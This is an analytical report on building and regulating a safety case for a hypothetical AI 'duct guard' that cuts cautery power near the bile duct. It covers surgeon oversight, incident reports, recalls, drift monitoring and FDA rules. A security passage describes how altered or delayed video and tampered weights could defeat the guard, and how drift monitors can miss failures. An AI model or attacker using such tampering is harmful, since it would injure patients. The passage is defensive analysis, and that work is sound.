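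In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a system that moved the camera for the surgeon throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs. Its network recognised the three active phases of the operation 87%, 92% and 97% of the time, but the idle phase only 74% of the time. Errors typically occurred when blood or smoke covered the view and the surgeon paused, and the network often classified these pauses as active work.

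Gao and colleagues consider these errors harmless, since little happens during a pause and the worst result is a badly aimed camera. That is reasonable for a camera holder, but the duct guard has to work when the cautery is live, which is also when smoke is most likely because the cautery is burning tissue. A smoke test averaged over the whole operation would understate the problem, so engineers should record the miss rate separately for approaches with smoke in view.

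The controller's distance measurement can also be wrong. The duct guard's proof assumes that the measured distance is at most 0.5 mm too large, and this distance depends partly on the measured position of the instrument. Yee and colleagues cite errors of 2.6–3.0 mm for the best methods of locating instruments without markers when nothing blocks the view, and 5.4–12.4 mm when something does. A printed pattern should give smaller errors. But if the error were 3 mm, the total for travel, measurement and heat would be 6.8 mm, more than the 5 mm margin, and the proof would fail even with a perfect mark. Engineers would have to measure the error with blood on the pattern as well as with the pattern clean.

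Protserov and colleagues likewise found that extra light could make a model mark dangerous zones as safe. The loss across these studies ranges from about 5% of the pixels marked as dangerous to most of the phase network's answers, so a manufacturer can't use a figure from another system.

### Faults and dishonest inputs

In a fault-injection test, engineers disturb a working system, for example by delaying a signal or corrupting a number, and record what it does. The duct guard's bench tests with a frozen picture and a stuck switch are examples.

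Some of the comparisons that Yee and colleagues made to choose a design also amount to fault injection. In the uncorrected data, the reading for an instrument's depth lagged 325 ms behind the readings for its angles. A policy trained on these data lifted the appendix in 19% of attempts, compared with 81% for one trained on corrected data. When the policy received the phase from a video predictor that was often wrong, full approaches fell from 81% to 25%. With another design, the same predictor led to violations in 94% of attempts.

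These faults are hard to detect because each reading looks plausible on its own. A check for missing or impossible values would probably pass them all. The same could happen in the duct guard. Its controller cuts the power if no new frame arrives within a set time, which deals with a camera that stops. But if a faulty video adapter keeps resending the last frame, frames still arrive on schedule and the controller keeps measuring an old distance. To catch this, the camera has to number and timestamp each frame, and the controller has to check both.

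Security tests add an attacker, which undermines the safety case in a more basic way because the 2% miss rate applies only to approaches as they naturally occur. If a single alteration to the video reliably makes the network miss the duct, an attacker who can alter the video can use it every time, and the miss rate under attack is close to 100%. The 149 recorded approaches provide no evidence against this possibility. The robustness proofs help only if the attacker's changes are no larger than those the proofs cover.

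The proof of the stopping distance also depends on untampered inputs, because its first step takes a distance from a video frame and assumes that the frame shows the scene as it is when the frame arrives. If an attacker delayed the video by half a second, the proof's reasoning would still be valid, but this assumption would be false and the patient would be unprotected. At 20 mm per second, the tip can travel 10 mm in that time, which is twice the margin.

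Cutting power to the cautery is not always safe either. An attacker who made the network label the whole image as duct could keep the cautery off while a surgeon was trying to seal a bleeding vessel.

A safety case that assumes its inputs haven't been tampered with should therefore state that assumption and support it separately. For the duct guard, this means assuming at least that the frames come from this camera at this moment, that the network's weights are the ones the engineers tested, and that nobody has changed the margin. Cryptographic signatures on the frames and a check of the software at start-up would support the assumption. They wouldn't detect ordinary faults inside the camera, so the guard needs tests for both tampering and faults.

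### Whether surgeons catch the misses

In the rabbit experiments, as in most plans for surgical robots, a surgeon was ready to take over. In the three completed operations, the surgeon did not need to touch the instruments once the policy had control, so the experiments don't show how reliably a surgeon would have caught a mistake. Researchers can measure that reliability only when the system makes mistakes, which happens less often as the system improves.

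The trials by Chen and colleagues included many mistakes, and testers stopped the robot when it seemed about to damage tissue. Their only task was to watch for trouble, in trials of at most 40 seconds, whereas a surgeon has much else to think about during an operation.

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated learned policies for a robot that follows the thread while a surgeon stitches, and concluded that this kind of help is feasible. A surgeon would probably see at once if such a robot failed to take the thread, but nothing visible happens when the duct guard misses the duct.

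If heat spreads 2 mm from the tip and the guard fails to cut power at the 5 mm margin, the tip has 3 mm to travel before heat reaches the duct. At the full speed of 20 mm per second, that takes 150 ms, which is probably too fast for a surgeon to notice the failure and react. In practice, the surgeon has to recognise the duct beforehand and slow down, so the catch rate depends more on recognition than on reflexes. Supervising a robot can be harder still. The controller in the rabbit experiments allowed speeds up to 50 mm per second, so an instrument at that limit would travel 50 mm if the surgeon took one second to intervene.

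The surgeon, who is supposed to protect against errors, can also introduce them. In the rabbit experiments, the policy relied on the surgeon to signal the phase with a keypress, and in the simulator a wrong phase badly disrupted the policy. A surgeon who pressed the key too early would cause this problem.

The hazard list that Hagiwara and colleagues drew up for diagnosis includes both relying too much on software and distrusting it when it is right, but a hazard analysis can't show how often surgeons would do either.

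Ordinary injury rates can't show how often surgeons catch the network's misses. Suppose, as in the hazard analysis, that the tip comes close to the duct in 1 operation in 20, and that every major injury starts with such an approach. The reported injury rate of 0.15–0.36% then means that surgeons working without a guard cause a major injury in 3–7% of approaches. If the network misses 2% of approaches, the network and surgeon both fail in 1% of approaches when surgeons catch half of the misses, and in 0.2% when they catch 9 out of 10. Both rates are below 3–7%, so the reported injury rate is compatible with either.

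This leaves an experiment on a simulator, in which surgeons face misses that the network actually made. The main difficulty is that real misses are rare. With one approach every 20 operations and a 2% miss rate, a miss occurs about once in 1,000 operations, so a surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would see one every ten years. A surgeon who sees five in an afternoon on the simulator will soon stop trusting the guard and start watching for errors, so the measured catch rate will be too high.

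In a better design, each surgeon performs a long run of approaches in which the guard works, then one in which it does not. With 20 good approaches before each miss, the 29 surgeons needed to support the 9 in 10 figure would perform 609 approaches, and all 29 would have to stop in time. Allowing for one surgeon who doesn't stop raises the number needed to 46. Even then, the result is probably optimistic, because surgeons on a simulator know that somebody is watching.

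A second group should perform the same approaches without the guard. Suppose 9 in 10 of these surgeons stop in time, but only 7 in 10 of those with the silent guard do. The difference would be the effect of relying on the guard, and a clearer display or better training might reduce it. If only 7 in 10 stop in both groups, the missed ducts are hard to recognise, and a display that reminds surgeons to look would help less. Repeating the no-guard test after surgeons have used the guard for a year or two would show whether they had become worse at finding the duct on their own.

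### What a lower catch rate costs

The catch rate determines how good the network has to be and therefore how much testing it needs. Throughout the table, the target is at most 1 injury in 10,000 operations, with an approach in 1 operation in 20.

| Misses that surgeons catch | Allowed miss rate | Approaches needed without a miss | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2% | 149 | About 2,980 |
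| 8 in 10 | 1% | 299 | About 5,980 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.67% | 448 | About 8,960 |
| 5 in 10 | 0.4% | 748 | About 14,960 |
| None | 0.2% | 1,497 | About 29,940 |

The length of the test depends on the share of misses that surgeons overlook. If surgeons catch 8 in 10 misses instead of 9 in 10, twice as many get past them, so the allowed miss rate halves and the test needs twice as many approaches. If they catch only 5 in 10, five times as many get past, and the test grows from 149 approaches to 748.

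This makes the simulator experiment worth running. Measuring the catch rate takes a few dozen surgeons, while a manufacturer that guesses it wrong could collect recordings from 3,000 operations when it needed 15,000. The manufacturer also has a reason to improve the display before the network, because a clearer display that raised the catch rate from 5 in 10 to 8 in 10 would reduce the test by about 9,000 operations.

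### Randomised trials

A randomised trial measures the overall effect of a device without estimating each factor separately. Hospitals randomly assign patients to surgery with or without the device, then compare their outcomes. The result reflects the network's errors, the surgeons' reliance on it, and any effects nobody thought to measure.

Ahmed and colleagues found few trials of this kind. Most of the 21 studies in their review used old records, came from a single centre or described prototypes. They describe the trial of blood pressure warnings as a preliminary trial at one centre, and it concerned anaesthesia rather than guiding the surgeon's hands. They also cite a 2021 review of AI in robot-assisted surgery, which found little prospective evidence of better results for patients.

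The blood pressure trial needed only 60 patients because researchers could measure the pressure in every one of them. Bile duct injuries are rare, so a trial of the duct guard would need far more. If injuries occur in 0.3% of operations and the guard halves that rate, a trial with the usual settings (an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm) would need about 15,700 patients in each group, or more than 31,000 in total. That is slightly more than the 29,956 operations needed to test the injury target directly.

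A trial could use a more common outcome, such as whether the cautery was ever live within 5 mm of the duct. This would happen in about 5% of operations without the guard and about 0.1% with it, so about 160 patients in each group would be enough. But the guard is built to cut the power near the duct, and the trial would confirm only that it does so in real operations. The manufacturer would still have to argue that this reduces injuries.

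## What incidents, recalls and monitoring show about devices in use

If 100 hospitals each used the duct guard to remove 500 gallbladders a year, they would treat as many patients in under eight months as a randomised trial of it would need. Most devices therefore get their largest test after release, but that test is poorly controlled. Nobody selects comparable patients, and when an operation goes wrong there may be no record of what the software was showing.

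### TruDi before and after machine learning

Both problems affect the dispute over TruDi, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are on a scan of the patient's head. The device went on sale in 2018, and in 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi.

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Reuters, 2026) examines reports to the FDA about TruDi. In about three years before the change, the agency received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In the four years after it, there were reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose,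 and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also alleges that Acclarent lowered its safety standards and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify this because a court order protects the supporting documents. Even if it is true, the figure means little without knowing whether it refers to the share of arteries recognised, average overlap with surgeons' outlines or something else.

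Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. Both cases were still open when Reuters published its report.

The learned component probably doesn't calculate the instruments' positions. According to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*, the 2021 software added two features. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on a CT scan taken before the operation, and the system alerts the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath finds the shortest route that doesn't cross bone. According to the FDA clearance summary for version 3 in Innolitics's database, a magnetic sensor in the instrument's tip provides its position,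 and version 2 used the same technology.

A wrong position on the screen could therefore come entirely from conventional parts. A wrong label could still contribute to an injury, because the alert might not sound as the instrument neared an artery. TruSeg resembles the duct guard in this respect, but it works on a scan that surgeons can check before they operate. Version 3 also lets them correct the labels by hand.

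In September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using certain curettes (scraping instruments) with TruDi software version 2.3.1, because the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units and lists fluid leaks and damage to the base of the skull as possible harms. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention machine learning. This fault could account for some of the reports, but the recall covers only one kind of instrument.

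### Why the reports cannot establish a cause or a failure rate

Reports about TruDi rose from about 2.7 a year before the change to about 25 a year after it, but nobody has published the number of operations, so we can't tell from the reports whether the rate per operation rose or fell. For example, if surgeons used TruDi in 5,000 operations a year before the change and 50,000 a year after it, the rate fell slightly, from 5.3 to 5 reports per 10,000 operations. If they used it in 5,000 operations a year throughout, the rate rose from 5.3 to 50.

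The reports are also unreliable. The FDA warns that they often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about the same incident, and that they can't by themselves show who or what was to blame. Staff may fail to report some incidents, and may report more once a device has been in the news.

A case outside surgery shows how much incident reports and a manufacturer's investigation can differ. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain every case fully, so outsiders can't tell how many of the reports were correct.

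These gaps also weaken the defence. If the reports can't show that the AI caused an injury, they can't show that it didn't.

To determine the cause of an injury, investigators would need the system's log from that operation, including the software version, tracked position, labels and any alerts, and a scan taken afterwards to show where the damage was. If the tracked position was wrong, they could look for a fault in the sensor or in the alignment with the scan used for navigation. If the position was right but the artery had no label, the learned component would be the most likely cause.

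Finding out whether machine learning raised the injury rate would require comparing injuries in operations with and without the new features, at similar hospitals and on similar patients. If arterial injuries normally happen in 1 operation in 10,000, detecting a doubling at the usual significance level and power would take about 235,000 operations in each group. Examining the logs would probably answer the question much sooner.

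### What recalls add

Recalls are better documented than incident reports because a company has acknowledged a problem. A recall doesn't always remove a device from hospitals, since the FDA also uses the word for corrections. Acclarent's remedy for the curette fault, for example, was a new software version.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions for 44. These categories do not separate faults in a learned component from faults elsewhere in the device.

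Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues describe this as about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Reuters reported it as about twice the recall rate of such devices, but the 43% is the share of recalls that came early, not the share of devices recalled. Only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year.

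For comparison, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,246 devices for between two and 12 years and found that companies recalled 10.7% of them. The rate was 16.1% in radiology, a common field for AI. A more recent study, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway*, found a rate of 11.4% for devices outside plastic surgery. AI devices do not seem to be recalled at higher rates than these, though many have been on sale for only a short time.

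Short follow-up also inflates the share of recalls that come early. If companies recalled devices at a steady rate, half of all recalls would come in the first year among devices followed for two years, but only a tenth among devices followed for ten. Lee and colleagues list the limited follow-up of devices cleared after 2022 as a limitation. Their survival analysis, which accounts for different lengths of follow-up, is better evidence that problems appear early. In year one, 3.4% of devices had their first recall, followed by about 1.6% a year in years two and three, and about 0.9% a year in years four and five.

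Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too soon. These companies may also sell more units, so more users could notice a fault. Findings by Dubin and colleagues are a further reason to interpret recall figures cautiously. High-risk devices, which need stronger evidence before approval, had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices, perhaps partly because companies and regulators watch them more closely.

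A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers in the recall study. However, in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren and Caiani (2026) also found that, among 903 devices, those with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. They estimated that devices people had used incorrectly had about three times the usual risk of recall, but plausible values ranged from no increase to more than tenfold.

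### What a device can log without knowing the right answer

Incident reports and recalls start when somebody notices a problem. Monitoring is meant to find problems earlier, but the duct guard can't log its misses because it has no independent source for the duct's position. It will log only the times it cuts power.

It can still record signals that tend to change when something is wrong:

- **Inputs:** brightness, blur, smoke, the camera model, and how often blood hides the printed pattern on the instrument.
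- **Outputs:** the share of frames in which the network marks a duct, the size of the mark, how far it jumps between frames, and the network's own uncertainty.
- **Surgeons' behaviour:** power cuts per operation, and how often surgeons switch the guard off.

Engineers use the term "drift" for a gradual change in these signals or in the device's performance. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on drift, including on methods for "detecting changes in input and output" (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* is a basis for discussion and sets no rules.

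Detecting drift requires a baseline, regular comparisons against it and a rule for raising an alarm. Suppose the network marks a duct in 60% of frames in an average operation, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between operations, and a hospital does 10 operations a week. The weekly average will have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points through chance alone. An alarm set three of these standard deviations below the baseline, at 50.5%, would go off by mistake about once in 14 years.

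If a new camera reduced the share to 45%, this alarm would catch the change in the first week 96% of the time. But if the share fell only to 55%, the alarm would take 13 weeks on average. A running total works better for small changes. Each week, the software subtracts the share from 60%, takes off another 2.5 points to allow for chance, and adds the result to the total, which it resets to zero whenever it turns negative. An alarm that goes off when the total reaches 10 points gives false alarms about as rarely as the simpler alarm, but catches the fall to 55% in about five weeks.

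An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed, but patients may not be in danger. For example, the hospital may be treating more people with inflamed gallbladders. A failure that raises no alarm is more dangerous. If the network starts marking a strip of fat that lies beside the duct and is about as wide, every output in the list could stay normal.

People therefore have to review recordings as well. They could start with the operations that set off an alarm, but they also need a random sample, or they would find only the failures that the signals can detect.

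### How long a doubling of the miss rate takes to show

If the network's miss rate doubles from 2% to 4% of approaches and surgeons still catch 9 misses in 10, the injury rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 operations. The table assumes 500 operations a year at each hospital and false alarms in at most 5% of periods.

| What people count | Expected before | Expected after | Alarm at | Chance that the alarm goes off |
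|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses at one hospital in a year | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Injuries at 100 hospitals in a year | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| Misses at 100 hospitals in three months | 12.5 | 25 | 20 | 87% |

A hospital working alone has almost no chance of noticing the doubling. Even if 100 hospitals shared every injury report, they would overlook it in the first year nearly half the time. Counting misses would reveal it much faster, because there are 10 misses for every expected injury, but a panel of surgeons would have to review 625 approaches every three months.

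This is a strong argument for pooling data, and the US has begun some work on it. In August 2026 ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, extended its network for reporting medical-device problems to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). In November its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable.

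The reporting network will probably have the same weakness as the FDA's reports, because it collects incidents but not the number of operations performed. The framework could be more useful if participating hospitals also counted the operations in which nothing went wrong.

### Who can stop a device

An alarm protects patients only if somebody acts on it. A surgeon can switch the duct guard off for one operation, and a hospital can suspend it in all its operating rooms. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has this authority before they introduce a device. They also need to decide who may return it to use.

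Neither a surgeon nor a hospital can protect patients elsewhere. Manufacturers usually recall devices voluntarily, but the FDA can order a recall if a company fails to withdraw a device that threatens public safety (*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices Are Dependent on the FDA Approval Process*). The agency rarely uses this authority, according to a US Government Accountability Office report (summarised in KFF Health News' *GAO Report Indicates FDA Rarely Pulls Defective Medical Devices Off Market*).

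The FDA also has fewer specialists to investigate. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and is still recruiting.

Suspending the duct guard would not always make patients safer. With a 4% miss rate, the guard would still allow only 2 injuries in 10,000 operations if surgeons catch 9 misses in 10. Surgeons without a guard cause major bile duct injuries in 15 to 36 of every 10,000 operations. Not all of these injuries involve the cautery, but the guard could probably get much worse before patients were better off without it, except at a hospital whose surgeons had come to rely on it and become less careful. A manufacturer should therefore set two limits in advance, one for starting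 an investigation and a higher one for suspending the device.

### Updating the network

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the network, which makes it a different component from the one the safety case covers. The FDA built its rules for devices that stay the same, as Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) explain in *FDA Oversight*. Under the 510(k) route, a significant change needs a new application.

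A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer release updates it can foresee without a new application, provided the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device and the updates follow it. The plan specifies the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what results they must achieve. TruDi version 3 had no such plan, according to its database entry, *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*.

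A plan for the duct guard might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on recordings from a new camera, as long as the type of output and the 2% limit stay the same. It would not allow the manufacturer to add liver operations or narrow the 5 mm margin, because either change would alter the hazard analysis.

Permission to release an update does not make the old evidence apply to it. After retraining, the manufacturer would have to go through the safety case claim by claim:

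| Part of the case | What happens after retraining |
|---|---|
| Claim 1: how often the tip comes close to the duct | Keep the count and continue monitoring |
| Claim 2.1: the controller cuts the power in time | Keep the proof of the program, but measure the timing again in case the new network is slower |
| Claim 2.2: the mark is accurate enough | Redo the tests on fresh recordings, the brightness proofs, the tests with moved instruments, the data report and the development log |
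| Claim 2.3: the installed network performs as tested | Repeat the tests on the operating-room equipment |
| Claim 3: surgeons catch 9 misses in 10 | Repeat the experiment with misses that the new network makes |
| Claim 4: false power cuts stay within the limit | Count them again, and keep the simulator results unless the cuts now come at different moments |
| Claim 5: the claims remain true in use | Set new baselines for the alarms |

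Claim 3 is the hardest to renew because the experiment needs at least 29 misses. A network that misses 1% of approaches would produce that many in about 58,000 operations, and one with a lower miss rate would take longer.

If surgeons behave as before and the new network misses the duct only in approaches that the old one also missed, the number of uncaught misses can't rise, even if surgeons now catch a smaller share of all misses. New misses in approaches that the old network handled correctly could raise that number.

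The manufacturer can look for new misses by running the new network silently during real operations while the old one still controls the power. The panel then reviews only the approaches in which the two networks' marks differ. Collecting 1,497 approaches at 100 hospitals would take about seven months. If none contained a new miss, the manufacturer could say with 95% confidence that new misses occur in at most 0.2% of approaches. In the worst case, where surgeons catch none of the misses, that rate would still add 1 injury in 10,000 operations, which is the whole target. The silent run is therefore enough only if it is longer than this and the old network was well inside its limit. Otherwise, the surgeons have to go back to the simulator.

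## What regulators ask for

Neither the FDA nor European Union law requires a safety case for a device like the duct guard. The National Health Service (NHS) in England does require one for health software, from both the manufacturer and the hospital.

| Where | What the duct guard's manufacturer would have to show | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The guard is at least as safe and effective as a similar device on sale or, if there is none, there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | The FDA |
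| England | The guard complies with device law and, if it counts as health IT, a written safety case shows that its clinical risks are acceptable | Device assessors, and safety officers at the manufacturer and the hospital |
| European Union | The guard meets the general requirements of device law and, from August 2028, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | A notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices |

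### Substantial equivalence in the United States

Most devices of moderate risk reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness, and that the new device performs at least as well. The TruDi summary uses typical reasoning of this kind when it states that versions 2 and 3 track instruments with the same magnetic technology.

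The duct guard might have no suitable predicate. Software that highlights anatomy does not control a cautery, and an ordinary cautery does not switch itself off near a duct. The FDA would probably decide that automatic power cuts raise new questions. The manufacturer could then use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The manufacturer would have to show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the guard could afterwards serve as a predicate for other devices.

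A competitor could then get a second guard cleared by showing that it misses the duct no more often than the first. The competitor would not have to justify the 2% limit, which a safety case would require. If the first manufacturer had overestimated how many misses surgeons catch, the limit would be too high for both guards.

Small losses can also add up. A test of a few hundred approaches cannot distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 2.2%. If each new guard missed 10% more often than its predicate, the fifth successor would miss 3.2% of approaches, even though every comparison had looked acceptable. But if someone has counted its failures, a predicate that hospitals have used for ten years provides evidence that no test before sale can match.

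### The assurance cases for infusion pumps

The FDA has already asked for safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids at a controlled rate. The agency received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps from 2005 to 2009. In draft guidance in 2010 and final guidance in 2014, it recommended that manufacturers include a "safety assurance case" in their 510(k) submissions to show that the pump adequately dealt with the hazards of its intended use and surroundings.

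The pump guidance shows that a safety case can be part of the equivalence route. The manufacturer still compares its pump with a predicate, and it uses the safety case to explain why the test reports and risk analysis together establish that the pump is safe. The FDA has not made safety cases a general requirement.

Infusion pumps were also an easier place to start. A nurse sets a rate in millilitres per hour, and engineers can check whether the pump delivers it. No such check exists for a neural network that marks the bile duct, so the network needs an explicit argument more than a pump does, but its safety case is much harder to write.

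### The draft on AI-enabled devices

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what to submit for a device that uses AI. It covers the model, the data, the tests, the risks and the plans for monitoring after release. It is still a draft. For fiscal 2026 the agency listed it among the documents it would finish if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

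AdvaMed, a trade association for device companies, objected that a "one-size-fits-all approach" would burden simple products and wanted the guidance to focus on deep neural networks. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also wanted to limit it to more complex AI (RAPS, 2025). Neither change would exempt the duct guard. AdvaMed still wants the guidance finalized because that would make the FDA's expectations more consistent (RAPS, 2025).

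### The draft on surgical robots

The FDA's 50-page draft guidance of September 2026 on robotically assisted surgical devices covers system stability and delay, control of the instruments' motion and position, imaging, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The duct guard doesn't move anything, so the draft would matter mainly if a company built the guard into a robot. The stopping-distance proof would then be useful, because it depends on limits for both delay and position error.

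The draft says little about autonomy. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post from an insurer, explains that the draft applies to teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and robots whose console is outside the operating room, although the FDA thinks some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. A robot like the one that removed appendixes from rabbits, in which a learned policy moved the instruments while a surgeon supervised, is probably excluded too, though this isn't obvious. If so, there would be the least guidance on making a safety argument for the robots that need one most.

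Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). In a letter dated 23 November, AdvaMed urged the agency to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive (Targeted News Service).

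The request about simulation is reasonable. In the rabbit study, the simulator helped to choose a design but probably overestimated that design's rate of violations, so manufacturers need to know which claims a simulator may support. Looser cybersecurity requirements would be harder to justify for any device that depends on timely video, as the duct guard does.

The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2–3 December 2026 on robots with autonomous or remotely operated capabilities. According to the FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the purpose was to learn about users' experience and exchange ideas that could help in weighing benefits and risks. Terminology was also on the agenda, so the agency had not yet settled what to call these machines. Another part of the US health department, ARPA-H, was already funding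 them. Medmarc reports that it will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for robots that treat strokes from inside blood vessels and for microrobots. (Under an executive order, FDA pages from this period may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older pages have "AI".)

### A competence test for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices in which generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content) is integral to the output. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas it discusses.

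The duct guard's network only labels pixels, so it is not generative, but the paper tries to solve the same problem of how to assess a component when nobody can list the correct output for every input. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's reasoning. Developers have traditionally tested a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for generative devices the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

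The FDA proposes to borrow from medicine instead. "Clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter", as Mondaq (2026) quotes the paper. They take exams, practise under supervision and face periodic reviews. The equivalent for a device would have three parts:

| For clinicians | For generative devices | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | Benchmarking | Standard tests of the finished device, away from patients |
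| Supervised practice | Clinical confirmation | Evidence from real or realistic clinical use |
| Periodic review | Monitoring after release | Repeated benchmarks, review of samples by clinicians, and checks for drift |

The most detailed account is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), though Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions. It lists ten areas for benchmarking. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, from medical knowledge to communication. Two concern consistency and performance across patient groups, and one is for systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. A device can fail by refusing too many legitimate requests as well as by accepting dangerous ones, much as the duct guard has limits on both false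 power cuts and misses.

For clinical confirmation, a manufacturer could run the device on old patient data, run it during real care without acting on its output, test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its output on real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

### How much evidence each device would need

The amount of evidence would depend on where the software falls on a grid. One axis is how independently it acts, from giving information to recommending an action, acting under supervision and acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics reports that the FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care high, even though both are only information.

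If the FDA used this grid for the duct guard, the guard would score high on both axes, because it cuts the power automatically and a wrong mark can lead to a severe injury. The guard is only Level 1 on the scale surgical roboticists use. The FDA's grid is the better guide here because it reflects what happens when the software is wrong.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is only partly right, because independence affects how likely people are to catch an error but not how often the software makes one. In the duct guard's injury calculation, independence corresponds to the chance that the surgeon fails to catch a miss. A manufacturer would still have to measure the miss rate, which is a separate factor.

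Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has also not said how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions relate to the three existing risk classes for devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them.

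### Where the comparison with clinicians breaks down

A large number of possible inputs is a weak reason to give up sample testing, because the size of the test depends on the permitted miss rate and not on the number of possible inputs. Showing that the duct guard meets its 2% limit takes only 149 approaches without a miss. The main difficulties are that the sample must resemble actual use and that somebody must be able to judge each answer. A competence test removes neither difficulty, and both are worse for a chatbot, because users can ask it anything and a question may have several good answers.

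Examiners who test people also rely on what they know about people. A surgeon who outlines the bile duct correctly in 150 videos has almost certainly learned what a duct looks like, but the network that Protserov and colleagues examined had partly learned where surgeons hold their instruments. A good score therefore supports a broader conclusion about a surgeon than about a network. This difference matters because the FDA wants to rely on competence in the cases that were not tested.

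A wrong conclusion about a network's safety can do more harm when many hospitals use copies of the network, because they all share any blind spot it has. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year brings the cautery close to the duct about five times. If the same network were used in 100 hospitals, each doing 500 of these operations a year, there would be about 2,500 such approaches.

Engineers can test software more thoroughly than they could test a surgeon, because they can give it thousands of cases, repeat them and change one detail at a time. But a model may have seen the test cases during training. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have this problem. A manufacturer would need fresh cases for the same reason that the duct guard's manufacturer needs fresh recordings.

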